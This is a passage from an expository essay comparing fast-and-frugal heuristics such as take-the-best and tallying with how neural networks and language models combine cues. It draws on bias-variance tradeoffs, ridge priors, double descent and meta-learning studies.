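A bag of rules, like any forward pass, lacks the search and stopping rules of take-the-best. Each neuron usually makes only a small difference to the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, the model still got most of the affected sums right because other rules made up for the loss. Someone following take-the-best who lost the deciding cue would move to the next one and might well choose differently.

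Tallying is closer because it uses every cue, but neurons contribute different amounts, and to hundreds of candidate answers at once. The result is a weighted sum of many small contributions.

The comparison is more direct when the task resembles the psychologists' own, with two options and a few cues. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. One cue, the larger number, favours 110 cm, while the other, the larger unit, favours 1.2 m. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and made many mistakes when they were close.

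In one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the true difference between the lengths explained 69 per cent of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other, but only 2 per cent when the lengths were close. A weighted sum using only the direction of the two cues explained 82 per cent overall and 76 per cent when the lengths were close. Changing the internal activity that represented the two differences also shifted the models' answers in the expected direction, so the cues influenced the answers as well as predicting them.

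When two metric lengths in different units are close, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, so the number and unit cues conflict. A weighted sum of two conflicting yes/no cues always follows the one with more weight, as take-the-best would. Lengths that are far apart separate the two rules. Always going by the unit would make 1 m longer than 900 cm, and always going by the number would make 8 mm longer than 3 km. The models made few mistakes of either kind, so the sizes of the differences must have mattered as well as their directions.

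The whole network is probably best compared to a statistical ensemble, such as a random forest. A random forest has hundreds of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data and considering only a few randomly chosen cues at each question. A single tree may be as short as the one for heart attack patients, but the forest is not frugal, because it combines the answers of all its trees. If 11 trees are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time.

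The comparison with a forest is imperfect because the trees in a forest learn separately and each gives a complete answer. A network's neurons are all trained together, later neurons use the output of earlier ones, and most neurons only narrow down the answer. In that respect a network is more like boosting, in which each new tree learns to correct the errors of earlier trees. In both forests and boosting, many weak cues can outweigh a strong one, even if every tree decides by a single cue. So one could call each neuron in the arithmetic circuit a heuristic and still accept the objection's claim that the network as a whole weighs thousands of features.

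## When ignoring information improves accuracy

Take-the-best, which decides by a single cue, has sometimes beaten methods that use every cue, although combining many weak rules, as a random forest does, usually predicts better than relying on one. Psychologists call it a less-is-more effect when using less information or computation gives more accurate judgments. Such effects are the main reason Gigerenzer's school gives for treating heuristics as more than a way to save effort. If ignoring information also made deep networks more accurate, training might make them frugal.

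### How a rigid rule can win

A rule that someone learns from examples can go wrong in two ways. It may be too rigid to capture the real pattern, an error that statisticians call bias. Or it may follow accidents in the particular examples, so that a different set of examples would have produced a different rule. Statisticians call this variability variance. For squared errors, the two add up:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

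Noise is the part that nobody can predict.

Suppose the best weight for a cue is 3. A rigid statistician always uses 2, so her squared error is 1, all of it from bias. A flexible statistician estimates the weight from n examples. His estimate is right on average but has a variance of 20/n across samples. A third statistician averages the fixed value of 2 and the estimate, giving the estimate a share of n/(n + 20).

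| Examples | Rigid | Flexible | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The rigid statistician, who ignores the data, does better than the flexible one with ten examples but much worse with a hundred. The compromise is best in every row, but only because the third statistician gave the data a suitable weight. To choose that weight, she needs a rough idea of how far the fixed value is likely to be from the truth.

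Tallying is rigid because it gives every cue the same weight, and take-the-best is rigid because it ignores how far cues overlap. If cities with a university nearly always have a famous library, then once we know a city has a university, learning that it has a famous library adds little. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a weighted sum to data, accounts for such overlaps. But it has to estimate them from the same examples as everything else, which gives it more chances to be misled by chance patterns in those examples.

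### The contests

In 1996, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein simulated people who knew varying amounts about 83 German cities and had to say which of two was larger. Take-the-best and regression were each right about 66 per cent of the time. This result measures fitting rather than prediction, because both methods took their cue validities or weights from the same 83 cities they were tested on.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a harder test in 1999, using 20 data sets on topics from house prices to the sleep of mammals. They fitted each method to half of the objects in a data set and tested it on both halves.

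| Method | Cues used per decision | Accuracy on the learning half | Accuracy on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the objects it had learned from and the least accurate on new ones, as one would expect from a method with high variance. Take-the-best was only three points more accurate on new objects, but it used less than a third of the cues. The researchers had also turned every numeric cue into a yes/no cue by splitting it at the median, which discarded details that regression could have used.

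In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against a decision tree, two methods that compare new cases with remembered ones, and a neural network trained by backpropagation. They concluded that less-is-more effects occur mainly when data are scarce. In their review of this debate, *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (2022), Binz, Gershman and colleagues point out that the earlier tests included the examples the methods had learned from, which favours a method that can memorise them. When Henry Brighton and others scored the methods only on new cases, take-the-best beat all its competitors.

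Those networks were tiny and learned from at most a few thousand pairs of objects. So the result is good evidence about learning from scarce data, but almost no evidence about networks trained on a large part of the internet.

Simple rules do particularly well with very small samples. In 63 data sets, Şimşek and Buckmann found that a few training pairs were enough to learn much of what simple rules require, and that tallying did substantially better than the other methods when there were very few pairs. Tallying requires only the direction of each cue, which people can learn quickly. Suppose a cue has a validity of 0.8, and someone sees a single pair on which it differs. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting its direction right, so her expected accuracy with this cue is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. If she sees three such pairs and goes with the majority, her expected accuracy rises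 to about 74 per cent, and it can never exceed 80 per cent.

The advantage of ignoring information disappears as the data grow. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data, which cover 22 houses and ten cues, such as the number of bedrooms. Take-the-best predicted which of two houses was more expensive better than regression did after 20 training pairs, but worse after 100. The structure of the data also matters. Binz and colleagues report Hogarth and Karelaia's finding that take-the-best does well when some cues are much more valid than others, and that tallying does well when they are about equally valid.

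### The cost of ordering the cues

Critics such as Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson objected in 2002 that most of the computation behind take-the-best happens before anyone uses it. Someone must first work out the validity of each cue. For 83 cities and nine cues, this means checking up to 3,403 pairs on each cue, or 30,627 comparisons, and knowing which city in each pair is larger. If take-the-best is frugal only because someone did this work beforehand, it resembles a network after computationally intensive training.

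In 2010, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig replied that a rough order of cues is good enough. In 19 data sets, take-the-best predicted well even after learning from very few objects, provided it could use the cues' original numerical values. For ten of the data sets, they also asked people to guess which way each cue pointed. In most of these, take-the-best did about as well with the guesses as with an order learned from half of the objects. People can also learn an order from others, as a young doctor does from a textbook.

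Searching for a better cue order than validity may not be worth the effort. Nine cues can be arranged in 362,880 orders. Martignon and Hoffrage found that the best of these gave the right answer for 75.8 per cent of the pairs of German cities, compared with 74.2 per cent for the order of validity. Searching for the best order in a small sample also risks picking one that suits only that sample.

The reply is convincing about the amount of learning data, but less so as a defense of the claim that take-the-best is simple overall. A young doctor with a textbook can skip the computation because other doctors have already done it. A fair comparison with a network would count the resources used in learning for both methods or for neither.

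### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Parpart and colleagues doubt that heuristics ever succeed because they ignore information. They base their argument on Bayesian inference, in which a person starts with assumptions about the world, called a prior, and revises them as data come in. It takes more data to overcome a stronger prior. The third statistician above works this way, with the fixed value as her prior.

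The simplest version of their argument concerns tallying. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors on the training pairs as small as possible. Ridge regression, a common variant, adds a penalty for large weights and minimises

sum of squared errors + θ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where θ sets the strength of the penalty. Mathematically, this is the same as starting with a prior that every weight is probably close to zero. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the person knows which way each cue points, so that no weight can have the wrong sign.

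As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and become equal to one another, because the data have less influence and the prior treats every cue alike. If the weights are all 0.004, their size doesn't affect the choice, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the larger total larger. Choosing with these weights is therefore the same as counting cues, so tallying is the limit of this kind of regression as the prior becomes infinitely strong. The limit is also tallying if the penalty uses the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, even though that penalty is known for setting many weights to exactly zero.

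They tested the idea on Czerlinski and colleagues' 20 data sets, using 10, 20 or 115 training pairs, 21 prior strengths and 1,000 random splits into training and test pairs. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every data set. Regression with no prior except the known cue directions also beat tallying, so tallying's advantage over ordinary regression depended on regression getting some directions wrong. With little data, regression can give a useful cue a negative weight, which is a worse mistake than a slightly wrong positive weight.

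Take-the-best needs a more complex model. The researchers make one copy of the answer for each cue and use every cue to predict every copy. The prior penalises only a cue's influence on other cues' copies. Without a penalty, every copy receives the same prediction as in ordinary regression. If the penalty is infinite, each copy depends only on its own cue, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. The model then chooses according to the copy whose prediction has the largest absolute value.

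Suppose three cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Options A and B have the same value on cue 1, cue 2 favours A and cue 3 favours B. The predictions are 0, 0.6 and −0.2. The largest is 0.6, so the model chooses A, as take-the-best would. If the model instead counts how many copies favour each option, it becomes a form of tallying that learns the directions of the cues from the data.

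With 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 data sets, and this form of tallying beat it in 11. Both are less-is-more effects, but a penalty of intermediate strength generally did better than either heuristic or ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics work when their rigid assumptions happen to suit the environment, and that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it.

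One limit of this conclusion is that the researchers found the best prior strength for each data set by looking at accuracy on the test pairs, whereas a person would have to choose a strength beforehand. A bad choice could make her less accurate than someone who just counts cues. But the best strength was roughly the same for small and large training samples, so she could reuse one learned from earlier problems of the same kind. The researchers also leave aside how much computation the models require. Finally, the second model chooses like take-the-best because the researchers added a decision rule, picking the copy with the largest prediction, that does not come from the prior.

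### Where this leaves the divide

Parpart and colleagues' result makes it hard to separate heuristic from nonheuristic methods. A regression with a very large but finite θ uses all the training data, yet it makes the same choices as tallying on nearly every pair. No particular value of θ turns it into a heuristic. This fits Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's view that strategies can ignore information to varying degrees.

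However, the continuum covers only part of what makes take-the-best frugal, because it describes how much the data can influence the weights but not how many cues a person looks up. At the take-the-best end, the model still computes a prediction from every cue before it picks the largest, so it makes the same choices as the heuristic without using its stopping rule.

Engineers often train neural networks with the ridge penalty, which they call weight decay. In a single weighted sum, this penalty leads towards tallying only if the directions of the cues are known. Otherwise, as the penalty strength θ grows, the weight of a yes/no cue becomes proportional to the number of training pairs it got right minus the number it got wrong. A cue with 40 right and 10 wrong would get three times the weight of a cue with 20 right and 10 wrong. The result is a compensatory rule that ignores only the overlap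 between cues. In a deep network, the penalty acts on many layers at once, and its effect has no such simple description.

### Whether deep networks gain from less

The bias-variance explanation seems to imply that large networks should predict badly. A network with billions of weights is so flexible that it can often fit every training example, including the mistakes in them. Statistics textbooks used to teach that error on new cases falls and then rises as a model gets more flexible, so a moderately flexible model predicts best.

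In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases falls, rises to a peak around the size at which it can just fit all the training data, and then falls again, often below the earlier minimum. At the peak, only one setting of the weights fits every training example, and the resulting curve is usually contorted. A larger model has many settings that fit, and the usual training methods tend to find one that gives a fairly smooth curve.

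Suppose a model has two weights and a single training example, which requires w₁ + w₂ = 2. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, including (2, 0) and (1, 1). Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both weights equally if they start at zero, so it ends at (1, 1). This solution has the smallest sum of squares, 2 compared with 4 for (2, 0). When two cues explain the data equally well, this kind of training therefore divides the weight between them, whereas take-the-best would use one and ignore the other.

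Deep networks are more complicated than this, and training doesn't always spread weight evenly, as the cancer classifier that relied on rulers shows. But the preference for small weights explains how a model with far more weights than it needs can still predict well without discarding any cues.

Double descent also produces a real less-is-more effect. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019 that near the peak, training a network on more examples could make it worse, in some cases even with four times as many. More examples move the peak towards larger models, so a network that was well past the peak can end up at it. In a result that resembles Parpart and colleagues' finding, Nakkiran and another group of colleagues proved in 2020 that, for certain linear models, a ridge penalty of the best strength prevents performance from getting worse with more examples or more weights.

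James Simon and colleagues extended this kind of result in 2023 to a model equivalent to a shallow network in which only the last layer learns. With the best penalty, its error on new cases falls steadily as the number of features or examples grows. These theorems do not cover deep networks with all layers trained, but they agree with what engineers see. A DeepMind team reported in 2022 that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion. But Chinchilla had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as Gopher's 300 billion.

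Large networks can still do better with less information in the prompt. Freda Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that language models solved fewer school mathematics problems when the text included an irrelevant sentence. Parpart and colleagues allow for this kind of less-is-more effect, in which someone does better without a piece of information because they would have misused it. Deleting the sentence helps only a model that gives it some weight, so the result doesn't show that the best possible network would be frugal.

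Ecological rationality, the fit between a decision rule and the structure of the environment, applies to deep networks. A learned policy, like take-the-best, may suit one environment and fail in another. Looking for rulers worked on photographs that dermatologists took but would fail on those that patients took at home. A person with several heuristics can switch to another when the environment changes, whereas a network depends on its training having covered the new environment.

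Networks can also face scarce data after training. A language model given ten examples of a new task in a prompt is in much the same position as someone who has seen ten pairs of cities. Its training then acts like a prior, and may reflect which simple assumptions usually work. In this situation, researchers have found networks that learn to decide by one cue.

### Networks that learn one-reason rules

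Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Each task consisted of ten pairs of options, and each option had four numeric cues. After each pair, the network received the right answer and used it to estimate a weight for each cue. It then predicted the next answer from a weighted sum of the cues. The true weights were hidden and changed with every task, so the network had to learn a general way of estimating weights from a few examples, an approach called meta-learning.

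The network trained in one of three environments:

- Known ranking: the cues always appeared in order of importance, but they could point either way.
- Known directions: a higher value on any cue always favoured the option, but the order of importance was unknown.
- Neither.

In some runs, the researchers penalised the network's description length, roughly the number of bits needed to store its weights. This favours networks with few connections and imprecise weights, and therefore simple ways of learning.

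To see which rules emerged, Binz and colleagues measured how unequal the four estimated cue weights were. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For d cues with positive weights, it is the sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all pairs of cues, counting each pair in both orders, divided by 2d times the sum of the weights. It is 0 if all the weights are equal, and its maximum is 1 − 1/d, so with four cues it can't exceed 0.75. The weights from earlier examples give a sense of the scale:

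| Weights | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (tallying) | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.38 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (a single cue) | 0.75 |

With the penalty and a known ranking, the network put almost all the weight on one cue. With the penalty and known directions, it weighted the cues almost equally. When neither the ranking nor the directions were known, its weights varied over the whole range, and it usually combined several cues. Without the penalty, the networks tended towards the same rules only early in a task, when they had seen few pairs, and later took more account of the individual cues.

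The effect of the penalty therefore depended on the structure of the environment. If the most important cue always comes first, a network can do fairly well by learning only which way that cue points. If all the cues point the same way, it can do fairly well by adding them up without learning anything. Both rules take very little storage. If neither is true, the network has to learn about every cue from the feedback, and the storage saved by a short rule doesn't make up for its lower accuracy.

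People seem to respond to the same structure. In one experiment, 28 students predicted the winners of contests between aliens with four numeric attributes, listed in order of importance. A single-cue rule best described the choices of 23 of them, even though they could look at the other attributes without penalty. They were right 68 per cent of the time on average, about as often as the single-cue rule but less often than an ideal learner.

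The network still reads every cue, even when three of the weights are close to zero. Binz and colleagues built in the weighted sum, so the network could learn its weights but could not stop after looking up one cue. Their penalty reduces how much the network has to store, whereas psychologists measure frugality by how much a person has to look up.

In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) applied a similar penalty to one part of a system of two recurrent networks, which were the same size and received the same inputs. They penalized the first network, the default policy, for the length of its description. The second, the control policy, chose the actions and was penalized for departing from the default. When the ranking of cues was known, the system decided by one cue. When the researchers reduced the penalty for departing from the default, the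 control policy began to weigh several cues, while the default policy continued to use one.

In a simpler experiment from the same study, a system learned to navigate a grid of rooms to a goal named at the start of each attempt. The goal was in the top left corner 90 per cent of the time and in the bottom right corner otherwise. The system learned to reach both. When the researchers disabled the control policy, the default policy headed for the top left corner regardless of the goal named. Ignoring the goal saved storage and was still correct nine times out of ten.

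Ignoring information in this way had a drawback, but it also helped the system find new goals. In another version, the system trained on half of the possible goals and then had to find the other half. It discovered a shortest route to a new goal in fewer attempts than a similar system without the description-length penalty. The short default could not memorise the old goals, so it had to store something more general about the rooms. A network can therefore benefit from a limit on what it stores about its training, much as tallying benefits from not storing the weights of the cues. But this was a small network in a grid of 11 by 11 squares, and the full system's control policy still used the information that the default ignored.

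The learning method can also push a network towards a simple rule. In 2025, neuroscientists reported that monkeys telling two images apart seemed to rely on the total activity in their visual system, which was higher for one image. Weighting each neuron by how informative it was would have been more accurate. In July 2026, another group presented a small model of this result. Networks trained by gradient descent learned the informative weights, while networks trained with Oja's rule weighted all the neurons about equally, which resembles tallying. Oja's rule strengthens connections between units that are active together and receives no feedback about right answers. When both images produced the same total activity, the networks trained with Oja's rule changed to a different solution.

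*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the penalty and changes the tasks instead. The researchers asked Anthropic's language model Claude 2 to invent about 7,000 decision problems with realistic cues and numbers for each of Binz and colleagues' three environments, and trained a separate transformer on each set. They call these models ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference". They tested them on Binz and colleagues' original tasks with four cues.

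| What the model could rely on | Average Gini coefficient at the tenth pair |
|---|---|
| Ranking of the cues | 0.34 |
| Directions of the cues | 0.07 |
| Neither | 0.18 |

Jagadish and colleagues describe the three results as one-reason decisions, equal weighting and a weighted combination. The second description is fair, but the first is too strong. The Gini coefficient of 0.34 is less than half the maximum of 0.75 and lower than the value for weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. It is barely high enough for the weights to be noncompensatory, since four noncompensatory weights always have a coefficient above 0.31, and many compensatory sets exceed 0.31 too. An average over many runs may hide some in which the model relied on a single cue, but on this evidence the model trained with a known ranking mostly gave one cue more weight and continued to use the others.

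The order of the three values is the same as in Binz and colleagues' study, so the structure of the tasks affects a network's weights even without a penalty. But Binz and Moskovitz needed the description-length penalty to get weights close to a single-cue strategy. Developers don't usually train large language models with such a penalty, and weight decay favours spreading weight over several cues. A language model might still learn to give extra weight to the first item in a list if the lists in its training data usually begin with the most important one. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same cues in different orders, with and without a note that the order means nothing.
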